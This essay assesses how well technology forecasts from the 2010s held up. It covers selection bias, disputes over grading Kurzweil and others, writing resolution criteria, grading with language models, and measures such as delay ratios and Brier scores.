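# Scoring a Decade of Technology Predictions Against What Happened

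## Who made the predictions, and what a prediction contains

Technology forecasters predict what a technology will be able to do, how many people will use it or how much money it will bring in. They made many predictions in the 2010s. Smartphones had spread across much of the world within a few years, and companies and investors were looking for what would come next, such as self-driving cars, virtual reality, artificial intelligence or perhaps a new computing platform to follow the phone. Many forecasters gave dates, often 2020 or 2025, and most of those dates have now passed.

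### The forecasters

Company executives made many of the best-known predictions. Their firms paid them, usually partly in shares, to build and sell the products they discussed. In September 2016 John Zimmer, co-founder and president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that private car ownership would "all but end" in major US cities by 2025. Fortune (2016) reported that Lyft was betting that self-driving cars would quickly remove the need to own a car, which would leave more people buying rides.

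Forecasts are part of what market research firms sell. Gartner, an American company that advises organisations on information technology, employed 1,294 analysts at the end of 2016 and had clients in 11,122 enterprises, according to its *Form 10-K*, an annual report to US regulators. Clients mostly bought the research by subscription, and the firm also sold consulting and conference places. Its customers included buyers and sellers of technology and institutional investors. Its predictions typically contain a date, a round number and the word "will". At a conference in Orlando in October 2016, Gartner (2016) announced that "By 2020, 100 million consumers will shop in augmented reality", which lays digital images over a view of the physical world.

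Predictions made such lists for reasons besides likelihood. Gartner's analysts submitted more than 160 candidates for its *Top 10 Strategic Predictions for 2015 and Beyond*, and the firm named relevance, impact and audience appeal among its criteria. It told clients to treat the chosen predictions less strictly than bets, as "planning assumptions".

Investment banks employ analysts to write research for investors, and the banks earn money when clients trade or when companies raise capital. The analysts typically forecast the size of a market and often compare it to something familiar. In Goldman Sachs' *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2016), the analyst Heather Bellini expected sales of the two technologies to reach $80 billion by 2025, which is about as large as the market for desktop PCs.

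Consultancies such as Deloitte and McKinsey sell advice to managers, and their public reports also advertise that advice. Deloitte, for example, predicted that 3D printing would spur a "second industrial revolution" and that the market would pass $8 billion by 2020. The British trade publication ITPro included this example in *2020 vision*, a look back at technology predictions that it ran in 2019, a few months before the deadline.

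ITPro also interviewed several professional futurists, who make their living from talks, books and advisory work, and they spoke frankly about how they word their predictions. Will Higham, who runs a futures consultancy, said, "It's safer to say something will be popular 'by 2025' than 'in 2024'." Brian David Johnson of Arizona State University said he always predicts ten years ahead because that is too far off to see clearly but close enough to show some signs of what is coming.

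The most methodical of the independent sceptics was probably Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *My Dated Predictions*, published on 1 January 2018, Brooks (2018) observed that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after the first working demonstration. He included a long list of his own forecasts and promised to mark them every year until 2050. Nobody paid him for this, but he had a stake in the field because he had founded robotics companies. Each forecast is brief. For example, he predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales "NET 2027", meaning "no earlier than 2027". The share in 2025 was below 8.5%. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from mid-2026, he recalled that some readers had taken great offence at his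 pessimism.

### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has four parts: an event or quantity, a date, a place or population, and a level of confidence. Most forecasts from the period lacked at least one of these.

When Facebook bought Oculus, a start-up that made virtual reality headsets, in March 2014, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "one day" immersive, augmented reality "will become a part of daily life for billions of people". (The full post is in History of Information's *Facebook Acquires Oculus VR, Designer and Builder of Virtual Reality Headsets*.) The prediction gives a rough population, but the event is vague, since people could disagree for years about what counts as a part of daily life. It has no date, so it can never turn out false. It expresses confidence only with the words "we believe".

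| Forecaster | Event or quantity | Date | Place or population | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, 2014 | Immersive, augmented reality in daily life | "One day" | Billions of people | "We believe" |
| Goldman Sachs, 2016 | $80 billion market for virtual and augmented reality | By 2025 | Not given | "Expects" |
| Zimmer, 2016 | Private car ownership all but ends | By 2025 | Major US cities | None |
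| Gartner, 2016 | Shopping in augmented reality | By 2020 | 100 million consumers | None |
| Brooks, 2018 | Electric cars reach 30% of car sales | Not before 2027 | United States | None |

Nobody in the table gave a probability, which is typical, so a later reader has to infer how sure each forecaster was. The press release for the same purchase, Facebook (2014), shows how hard this can be. Near the top, Zuckerberg says that Oculus "has the chance to create the most social platform ever". A legal notice at the bottom, of the kind that American companies attach to statements about the future, lists among the risks that virtual reality is "an emerging and unproven technology". In the same notice, both companies disclaim any obligation to update their forecasts. Nor can a reader infer Facebook's confidence from the price, about $2 billion, because a buyer can sensibly pay a lot for a small chance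 of a very large prize.

Some forecasts cannot be checked even though they seem to have all the necessary parts. Gartner's 2016 list also included the prediction that by 2020 algorithms would "positively alter the behavior" of more than a billion workers. This has a date, a population and a number, but it is hard to think of anyone who could have counted the workers affected.

The wording of a date also affects whether a prediction counts as correct. "By 2025" allows any time up to the end of the period, while "in 2024" allows twelve months, which is why Higham preferred the first. Brooks's "no earlier than" sets only a lower limit, so the forecast is still right if the event never happens. He now thinks the dates he gave in 2018 for people on Mars were "wildly optimistic", but he expects to mark them as "not wrong" when they fall due because he framed them as earliest dates. For some other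 events he also gave a latest year, which is riskier and more informative.

### Capability, deployment and revenue

A capability forecast is about what a technology can do, a deployment forecast is about how many people or firms use it, and a revenue forecast is about how much money it brings in or attracts. The 3D printer, which builds objects layer by layer, usually from plastic, is an example of how widely capability, deployment and revenue can diverge.

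The futurist Tom Cheesewright told ITPro that he had expected home printers to become much more capable than they did. He enjoyed his own, but he had an engineering degree, and he thought the machines were "still pretty flaky" for the average buyer.

On deployment, Gartner predicted in 2017 that customers would buy 6.7 million printers by 2020. Manufacturers sold about half a million in 2018. ITPro's account is not quite clear about whether Gartner meant annual sales or a running total, but half a million a year looks well short of the forecast either way.

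One of the revenue forecasts did better. Deloitte predicted a market of more than $8 billion by 2020, which was close to ITPro's figure of about $7 billion for 2019. Gartner's forecast of more than $18 billion was far too high by that measure, though the two firms may have defined the market differently. Only a small part of the $7 billion came from the desktop machines that most people picture as 3D printers. Anyone who read Deloitte's forecast as a prediction that households would own 3D printers would therefore have been badly misled, even though the revenue figure was nearly right.

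Companies can also spend heavily on a technology long before it has many users. When Facebook agreed to pay $2 billion for Oculus, the start-up had taken about 75,000 orders, all for kits meant for software developers.

Brooks has written most about the gap between capability and deployment. His August 2026 essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separates the time it takes to turn a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration (ten to twenty years, he estimates), the much faster spread of hype, the time from a well-engineered product to mass use, and the fifty years or more of large-scale use needed to reshape an economy. He thinks people go wrong by jumping between these. Even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically needs twenty years or more to spread. His example is Linux, a free operating system that dates from 1991. He writes that every computer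 science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. These are one experienced man's rules of thumb, and he picked the examples himself, but the distinction between the time scales holds up even if the numbers are wrong.

### Horizon, reference class, base rate and calibration

The *horizon* is the time between the day someone makes a forecast and the day it falls due. One forecaster can use several. Zimmer's claim about car ownership had a horizon of about nine years. In the same essay, he also predicted that self-driving vehicles would provide the majority of Lyft's rides within five years (*Lyft Co-Founder*). More can go wrong in nine years than in five, and Gartner advised its clients to treat predictions with longer horizons as less likely to come true.

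A *reference class* is a group of past cases used to judge a new claim, and the *base rate* is the share of those cases that came true. Suppose a client in 2016 wanted to know whether 100 million people would shop in augmented reality by 2020. The client could look at Gartner's earlier predictions. Gartner rated its own accuracy since 2010 at 78%, according to IT World Canada, which made the claim look fairly likely. The client could also have used past forecasts about new consumer gadgets, from any source, and might well have found a lower rate. Neither class is the correct one, and much of the disagreement about technology forecasts is over which past cases are similar enough to count.

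In a comment under Brooks's August 2026 essay, a reader suggested that the cycles he described were getting shorter, and that with generative AI, what once took fifty years might now take ten. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that people had made it in every one of his historical cases. He puts AI in the same class as electrification and container shipping, whereas the reader thinks recent technologies form a faster class. Brooks's reply does not refute the reader, because whether adoption has sped up is an empirical question that a list of older technologies that spread slowly cannot settle alone.

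*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on certain days and it rains on seven in ten of them, the service is well calibrated at that level. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being right often, for example by giving 30% confidence to predictions that come true three times in ten.

Gartner's 78% is hard to interpret. Gartner scored its own predictions, and it attached no probabilities to them, so there is nothing to compare the 78% with. A reader who took every "will" as near certainty would conclude that the firm was overconfident, while one who took the predictions as planning assumptions, as Gartner asked, might think 78% rather good.

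### Why a decade

According to an old joke, futurists like to forecast twenty years ahead because they will have retired by then. In *On Futurism*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson responded that a lifetime has room for three rounds of twenty-year forecasts, made at ages 20, 40 and 60 and checked at 40, 60 and 80. People could then listen to the eighty-year-olds with good records, but Hanson suspected that the public would mostly ignore them unless they were already famous for something else.

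Ten years is a more practical span, long enough for predictions with dates like 2020 and 2025 to be checked and short enough that many of the same people and firms are still making predictions, now often about AI. Zuckerberg still runs his company, since renamed Meta. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, was publishing on the economics of AI in 2026. Brooks has added five new predictions that run to the start of 2036, on topics including humanoid robots and large language models. Readers can therefore compare these forecasters' current predictions with their earlier ones.

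Forecasters erred in both directions. They mostly expected adoption too early, and even Brooks, whom many readers in 2018 took for a pessimist, concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. But he also says he did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 launches, from a total of 46 when he wrote his list to 582 by the start of 2026, which is very fast growth for any complex piece of hardware. Many forecasts of what AI would be able to do, and of how much companies would spend on it, were also too low. Discounting every bold claim of the 2010s by a fixed amount would therefore have worked well for headsets but badly for AI.

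## Choosing the predictions and turning them into claims that can be judged

Any verdict on the forecasters of the 2010s depends on which forecasts are counted. Lists of famous failed predictions often include one by Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive when the iPhone came out, who said there was "no chance" of it getting significant market share. Such lists contain only wrong predictions, so their accuracy would be 0% even if the same people had been right about everything else.

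A forecaster's own favourite hits have the opposite fault, because hardly anyone goes back to count the misses. The programmer Dan Luu, who published a long study of futurists in 2022, pointed out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to advertise.

Futurists also complain about selection, sometimes with reason. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), the inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that one commentator had listed three of his accurate predictions and five "false" ones, and had left out nearly all of the 127 he considered right. His own count is very generous, but he was right that eight hand-picked examples cannot give an accuracy rate.

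Some selection happens before publication. Gartner, for example, cut its analysts' candidates down to a top ten. A reader who scored all ten would learn how accurate the published predictions were, but less about what the analysts believed.

### Fairer ways to choose

The most obvious remedy is to grade every prediction on a complete published list. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. It made 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate was 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Brooks's yearly scorecard works the same way.

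These authors don't hide their misses, but an author who expects to publish a score can still fill the list with safe predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won 23 out of 23 public bets, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. Luu notes that someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. The length of a list can also mislead, because forecasts about the speed of laptops, supercomputers and particular programs will tend to succeed or fail together. A hundred such forecasts may contain only a handful of independent tests.

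Another remedy is to let someone else draw up the list. This stops the grader from picking predictions that favour a particular result, but the other person may have selected for something too, usually fame. An encyclopaedia's list of a futurist's predictions, for example, probably leans towards the bold ones, because those are the ones people write about.

Random sampling avoids both problems if the sample is large enough. Before the researcher Stuart Armstrong organised a full assessment of Kurzweil's predictions, he drew ten at random and judged five to be at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. With five successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 19% to 81%, which rules out very little. Fifty in a hundred would narrow it to roughly 40% to 60%. Random sampling also requires a complete list of predictions, which does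 not exist for people who make most of theirs in interviews. For one long book, Luu instead started at the first page and graded every prediction until he stopped reading.

### Two studies of futurists

Luu took his futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, leaving out several who had made no predictions he could find or grade. Every futurist he graded from that list had a poor record. He wanted to compare them with better forecasters, so he added a few he remembered as having been right.

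| Forecaster | How Luu chose them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Wikipedia's list | 7% |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Wikipedia's list | 3%, from about half of one book |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | Wikipedia's list | 10% |
| Jacque Fresco, author of *Looking Forward* | Wikipedia's list | None right among the few already due |
| Buckminster Fuller, inventor | Wikipedia's list | 0%, from very few |
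| Gerard O'Neill, physicist | Wikipedia's list | About 0%, from very few |
| John Naisbitt, author of *Megatrends* | Wikipedia's list | Too vague to score |
| Alvin Toffler, author of *Future Shock* | Wikipedia's list | Mostly too vague to score |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | Memory | 50%, from nine |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | Memory | 100%, by Caplan's own count |
| Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders, 1990s | Memory | No dates to score, but "uncanny accuracy" |

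Luu concluded that good forecasters know their subject in depth and study their own mistakes, while poor ones apply one or two big ideas to everything. This is plausible, but the table supports it only weakly. He admits that picking people from memory "introduces quite a few potential biases", and a person who looks for accurate forecasters will find some whether or not their methods work. He defends choosing Yegge on the grounds that Yegge continued to be right after Luu first noticed him. But Ballmer had the same sort of inside knowledge as the Microsoft leaders Luu admired, and he was badly wrong about the iPhone. The low scores for the Wikipedia group are more reliable evidence because Luu did not choose its members.

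Holden Karnofsky reached a much kinder verdict in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and was arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. To test the common reply that people cannot foresee anything so far ahead, he commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. They owe that fame to their stories, so he was not selecting them for the accuracy of their predictions.

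Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction. It extracted the predictions and had contractors score them. Karnofsky kept only the predictions about events at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
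| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the percentages that leave out the ambiguous group. Luu objected that near misses should count as misses. He is right, but counting them that way only lowers the score across all three writers from 44% to 37%, which is still far above the score of anyone on the Wikipedia list.

Arb and Luu disagree mostly about what counts as a prediction. Arb marked as "unambiguously right" a remark that computers "may well" foster human creativity, and a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Luu would have excluded both, because neither could have turned out false. Few of the predictions came with dates, and where a date was missing, Arb usually used the writer's average time horizon. Removing all the vague successes would lower the scores, but nobody has published by how much. Luu expected the three writers to still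 score well above the futurists he assessed, so some of the difference is probably real.

Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and a hit rate near one half on unobvious claims is an encouraging answer. Arb rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, and on the hardest (4 or 5) Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Luu asked whether a reader should rely on a futurist's specific claims, which is a stricter test. "Fine" reasonably describes Asimov's record on Karnofsky's question, but it would poorly describe any of these records to someone about to invest money based on a single prediction.

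### Why Kurzweil's scores run from 94% to 7%

No futurist has had their predictions graded by more people than Kurzweil, who forecasts by extending exponential trends in computing. Nearly all the scores in this table are for predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years in detail.

| Grader | Predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% correct or "essentially correct" |
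| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% correct or "essentially correct" |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| A separate volunteer group, 2013 | The same 172 | 30% true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 from Wikipedia, mostly for 2019 | 7% true |

Kurzweil's 86% covered only his predictions for 2009 from one book. The figure became famous through people such as Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. Diamandis described it as the record for the 147 predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's". When Luu checked the claim, he graded the Wikipedia list Diamandis had cited as evidence, and well over half of its entries were about 2019. Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% are therefore scores for largely different predictions.

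The two assessments that Armstrong organised give some idea of how much the time horizon matters. Both used a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that volunteers rated 42% of the statements for 2009 true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For 2019, 34 assessors rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecidable, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Moving from a ten-year to a twenty-year horizon therefore lowered Kurzweil's share of true or weakly true ratings by about 18 points, although the volunteers were mostly different people and may have been harsher.

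Another part of the gap comes from how graders divide up the text. Kurzweil wrote long sentences full of "and", which can be split in different ways. His own count of predictions for 2009 rose from 108 in January to 147 in October, and Armstrong found 172. As a rough limit, if all 127 of Kurzweil's claimed successes stood and all 25 of Armstrong's extra statements were failures, the score would be 127 out of 172, or 74%. Splitting alone can therefore hardly explain more than about 12 of the 44 points between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers'.

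Splitting a compound prediction can still change the verdict in individual cases, in either direction. Kurzweil predicted computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this false because only the book-sized computers had arrived and the four sizes were joined by "and". A grader who split the prediction into four claims would have found one of them true, and Kurzweil called it "essentially correct". He also predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil credit for predicting that local roads would change little.

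Generous readings of vague wording explain most of the rest. Kurzweil predicted that computers would "routinely" have cameras and reliably recognise their owners' faces, and he marked this correct while conceding that face recognition was "not widely used yet". His evidence for computers embedded in clothing included running shoes with a microprocessor in the sole, which is reasonable, but also a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, which should not count. He also marked as correct the prediction that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used". The journalist John Rennie called these chips a niche product in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), citing a market survey forecasting that they would reach only about 6% of the chip market outside memory by 2015.

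Rennie complained more generally that Kurzweil read his own predictions loosely or literally, depending on which made them true. Kurzweil defended his prediction of displays that project images into the eye by noting that he had never said they would be common. Luu pointed out that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so if a few military devices are enough to make the prediction true, it was hardly a prediction.

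Kurzweil also gave himself credit for twelve predictions that had not yet come true but that he expected to within a few years. Without them, his score falls from 86% to 78%. He argued that if a computer passed the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, he would lose his bet on it but his vision would still be "essentially correct", because his critics thought he was wrong by centuries. A forecast that misses by four years can still be very informative, but a grader should record the size of the miss instead of hiding it by marking the forecast "correct".

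The last drop, from 24% to 7%, is mostly due to partial credit. Luu, the hostile grader, gave none for weakly true statements. Without that credit, the volunteers' score for 2019 is 12%, close to his 7%.

Luu thought even the 12% was too high. It is the share of all individual ratings that were "true", and he objected to pooling ratings when people had skipped some statements. He preferred to average the ratings for each statement and round to the nearest point on the scale, which leaves 3 true statements out of 105. However, this also cuts the false ones to 32, or about 30%, because averaging people who disagree pulls scores towards the middle. The skipping was not serious either, since 24 of the 34 volunteer assessors rated all 105 statements. The pooled figures seem a fair summary of what the assessors thought, but the 12% is not the share of predictions that everyone accepted.

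Graders using the same scale can still disagree substantially. The two groups of volunteers in 2013 were 12 points apart on the same 172 statements. In 2020 the assessors were unanimous on only five statements, and they marked all five false.

### Two predictions for 2025, converted

*Resolution criteria* are the written conditions under which a forecast counts as true or false. They should state the quantity, threshold, place, deadline and data source. Anyone writing them for an old prediction has to make choices that the forecaster never made, and some of those choices determine whether the prediction counts as true. This is a serious problem for forecasts about "self-driving" cars, because companies have used the term for very different things.

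In May 2015 Diamandis published a list of predictions for 2025. One was that $1,000 would buy a computer capable of 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, which he equated with the speed of the human brain. He gave exact figures but did not say what counts as a calculation. Luu found the same problem in Kurzweil's prediction of a $1,000 computer doing a trillion calculations a second by 2009, and graded that prediction "undefined".

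Kurzweil had marked it correct, and his method offers a usable precedent. He priced a computer from its parts, with up to $600 for a graphics card and $400 for everything else, and counted the card's peak speed. A similar rule for Diamandis would be:

*True if, at any time in 2025, a buyer in the United States could assemble a complete computer from new parts with a total list price of $1,000 or less, and its maker's stated peak speed was at least 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second.*

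The rule must also specify a precision, the number of bits the chip uses to represent each number. Scientific simulations typically use 64 bits, graphics 32, and some AI programs as few as 4. A chip can do many more calculations per second when each number uses fewer bits. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5070, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 at a list price of $549, leaves about $450 for the rest of the machine. The card's approximate peak speeds are as follows.

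| Precision | Operations a second | Shortfall from 10<sup>16</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | About 20,000 times |
| 32-bit | 3.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> | About 320 times |
| 4-bit, with a shortcut that skips zeros | 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | About 10 times |

The prediction is false at every precision, but the choice of precision matters if a grader allows verdicts between true and false, as Arb did. A grader might call a result ten times too slow a near miss for a forecast made ten years ahead, but not one 320 times too slow. If Diamandis had said 10<sup>14</sup>, the prediction would have been true in 4-bit arithmetic and false in 32-bit. The fairest choice is probably 32-bit, since graphics card speeds were usually quoted that way in 2015, and a grader should not judge a forecast more favorably by using a unit that became popular later.

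Diamandis also predicted more than 100 billion connected devices by 2025, each with a dozen or more sensors. Here the result depends on what counts as a device. The research firm IoT Analytics estimated that there were about 21 billion connected "things", such as meters, cameras and machines, in 2025. That figure leaves out phones, tablets and computers, which might add another ten billion. If both groups count as devices, the forecast was too high by a factor of at least three.

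A looser definition would include radio tags, the paper-thin labels that shops and warehouses attach to clothes and parcels. They have no battery and transmit only when a scanner powers them. Manufacturers shipped roughly 50 billion of one common type in 2024, according to the RAIN Alliance, the industry's trade association. Two years of shipments at that rate would reach 100 billion, and the forecast would come true if the grader counted tags that people had already thrown away.

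Very few of those tags contain even one sensor, so the other half of the prediction is false. The prediction is therefore false on both definitions if it is graded as a single statement. If it is split in two and tags are included, it scores one out of two. Most readers in 2015 would have pictured something more like a thermostat than a clothing label, and both halves are false on that reading.

### Grading with language models

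Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, which is too much work to repeat for every executive and analyst who made predictions. Jonny Spicer tried to automate the extraction and scoring in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025), by giving OpenAI's models a newspaper article by Asimov. The automated version found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found in the article, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb, on a scale of right, ambiguous and wrong.

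Seven out of ten is promising for a first attempt, but it comes from only one article, and Spicer also used a language model to match the two lists. Extraction was less stable than scoring. GPT-4o found 6 to 17 predictions in the same article on different runs, and o1 found 12 to 17. Spicer suspected that the model missed two predictions about space because it merged them with others. Kurzweil's human graders had the same trouble deciding whether to split or combine predictions.

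Both of those models date from 2024, and later ones would very likely do better. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Andrej Karpathy (2025) had GPT-5.1 grade a month of ten-year-old comments from a technology forum on how well they had predicted events. The 930 model calls cost about $60 in total, according to the project's results page, *HN Time Capsule*. Grading is affordable at that price, so the remaining question is how often the grades are right.

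Automated systems resolve forecasts correctly most of the time when the resolution criteria are clear. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that wrote and resolved 1,499 questions. A professional forecaster checked a random 100 of them and found 4 errors. The researchers estimated the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. (The estimate is 5/102 rather than 4/100 because they began by treating every error rate as equally likely.) Errors were more common on questions with no valid answer. The forecaster thought 3 of the 100 questions were of this kind, but the system caught only one and gave a confident yes or no to the other two.

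This is a serious weakness for grading futurists, because so many of their predictions have no valid answer. Better models may not remove the weakness. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text classification in general, found that models agree with people about as much as people agree with each other, and that both kinds of agreement fall when a text is ambiguous. A model grading "computers will disappear" has to choose between the same readings as Rennie and Kurzweil did. Running the model several times, with strict and then charitable instructions, would at least show which verdicts depend on the reading.

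### A checklist

- Decide which predictions to grade before looking up the outcomes, and record who made the list and why.
- Grade all of them, or a random sample of at least several dozen.
- Copy each prediction in full, with its date. Choose one rule for splitting compound sentences and apply it throughout.
- Write resolution criteria with a quantity, threshold, place, deadline and data source, using words as readers would have understood them at the time.
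- Where two readings are reasonable, judge both and report both verdicts.
- Count vague predictions and near misses separately, and show the score with and without them.
- Use at least two graders and publish how often they agree. If one is a language model, have a person check a random sample, including some predictions that nobody can judge.

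## Measuring how wrong a forecast was

A grader has to measure a prediction's error in time, quantity or confidence. Any of these measurements can mislead on its own.

### Errors in time

The *delay ratio* is the time an event took divided by the time the forecaster allowed for it.

delay ratio = actual time ÷ allowed time

*Deep Shift* (2015), a World Economic Forum report on coming technologies, predicted that three-quarters of the world's population would have regular internet access "in only a few years". ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 74% of people were online in 2025 and 76% in 2026, so reaching three-quarters took about eleven years. The delay ratio is 11 ÷ 5 = 2.2 if "a few years" means five, or 11 ÷ 3 = 3.7 if it means three.

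The delay ratio lets a grader compare forecasts with different horizons, but it doesn't show how many years late a product was. A firm that promises a product in one year and takes two has the same ratio as a firm that promises one in ten years and takes twenty, although the first is one year late and the second is ten.

For an unresolved forecast, the grader knows only a lower bound.

delay ratio > time elapsed so far ÷ allowed time

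*Deep Shift* also forecast that 90% of people would have regular internet access by 2024, nine years after the forecast was made. Eleven years after the forecast, the figure was 76%, so the delay ratio is more than 11 ÷ 9, or about 1.2. This lower bound will rise every year until the figure reaches 90%.

Leaving out unresolved forecasts because they have no final delay ratio makes the forecaster look more accurate, since events that have not happened yet tend to have the longest delays. Suppose someone made three forecasts in 2015 and allowed five years for each. One event happened after 5 years, another happened after 7.5, and the last had still not happened after 11. The two resolved forecasts have an average delay ratio of (1 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25. Including the last one at its lower bound of 11 ÷ 5 = 2.2 raises the average to about 1.6, and the true average must be higher.

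The median, or middle value, is 1.5 however long the last event takes, so it is usually a safer summary than the average. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use methods such as the Kaplan–Meier curve, which includes those patients for as long as researchers observed them.

Elapsed time alone doesn't show whether an event is late or will never happen. If a forecaster predicted that one product would succeed and it lost to a different one, the forecaster made a direction error, but for decades the forecast may look merely overdue.

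### Errors in quantity

For a forecast of an amount, such as sales or number of users, the *size error* is the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted amount to the actual amount.

size error = log<sub>10</sub>(predicted ÷ actual)

A size error of 0 means the forecast was exact, 0.3 means it was about twice the actual value, and 1 means it was ten times the actual value. Negative values mean the forecast was too low. A forecast that 90% of people would be online in 2025, when the actual figure was 74%, would have a small size error of log<sub>10</sub>(90 ÷ 74) = 0.085.

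The logarithm puts forecasts that are ten times too high and ten times too low at the same distance from zero. With plain percentages, the first would be 900% too high and the second only 90% too low. But errors in opposite directions can cancel when averaged, so someone who overestimated headset sales tenfold and underestimated AI spending tenfold would have an average size error of zero. A grader should report both the average of the signed errors, which shows bias, and the average of their absolute values, which shows accuracy.

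A forecast can have a small size error without being useful, because some quantities barely change. For example, anyone can predict next year's number of cars in the world to within a few per cent.

### Errors in confidence

The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, applies to forecasts stated as probabilities. The forecaster assigns a probability *p* to each of *N* events, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

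Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) × the sum of (*p* − *o*)²

Suppose a forecaster gives two events an 80% chance and only one of them happens. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, and the score is their average, 0.34. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance always scores 0.25.

Forecasters cannot expect to improve their Brier score by exaggerating. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on what the forecaster states, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

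The score ignores how close a miss was. It also depends heavily on the questions, since anyone can score near zero by forecasting that the sun will rise. The *skill score* accounts for easy questions by comparing the forecaster's score with that of a simple baseline forecast on the same questions.

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ rival's error)

A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.15 has a skill of 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25 against a rival who scores 0.20. A skill of zero means the forecaster did no better than the rival, and a negative skill means the forecaster did worse.

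The usual comparison is with a forecast of no change. In 2015, *Deep Shift* put the share of people online at 43%, so a no-change forecast for 2025 would also have been 43%, with a size error of −0.24. Compared with that, the forecast of 90% has a skill of 1 − 0.085 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.6. The 90% threshold was too high, but it was much closer to the actual share than 43% was.

A better rival forecast would reverse that result. About 16% of people were online in 2005, and extending the next decade's growth for another ten years would have given a forecast of 70%, which is closer to the actual 74% than the original forecast of 90%. A skill score therefore means little unless the grader chose the rival forecast before seeing the results and says which one it was.

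### The Deep Shift survey

The *Deep Shift* report suits these measures because it gives a complete list of forecasts, each with a number. In March 2015 a World Economic Forum council on software and society asked people when they expected 21 "tipping points", which it defined as moments when a technology becomes mainstream, and received 816 responses. The report describes the respondents as executives and experts from the information and communications technology sector, though the World Economic Forum's *5 ways tech shifts are impacting humanity* (2015) also mentions young people and academics.

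Respondents could choose answers ranging from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or "never". The Forum published the average expected year for each event, leaving out the people who answered "never". It also published the share of respondents who answered ten years or less, and presented this as the share expecting the event by 2025.

The average predicted year and the share of respondents who expected an event by 2025 can give different impressions. Most respondents (78%) expected driverless cars to make up 10% of cars on US roads by 2025, but a minority gave much later dates, which raised the average to 2026. The average for an AI system on a company board was also 2026, but it excluded the 31% of respondents who answered "never". Only 1% answered "never" for driverless cars, the lowest figure on the list.

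Nobody could remove the failed predictions afterwards, but the council had filled the list with changes it expected to happen. Its chair ran a trade association for software companies. Three of the questions are about 3D printing and two are about blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind Bitcoin, so the list amounts to fewer than 21 independent tests. It also has no question about how much companies would spend on AI or whether AI would write usable text and code, so it can't show whether forecasts in those areas were too low.

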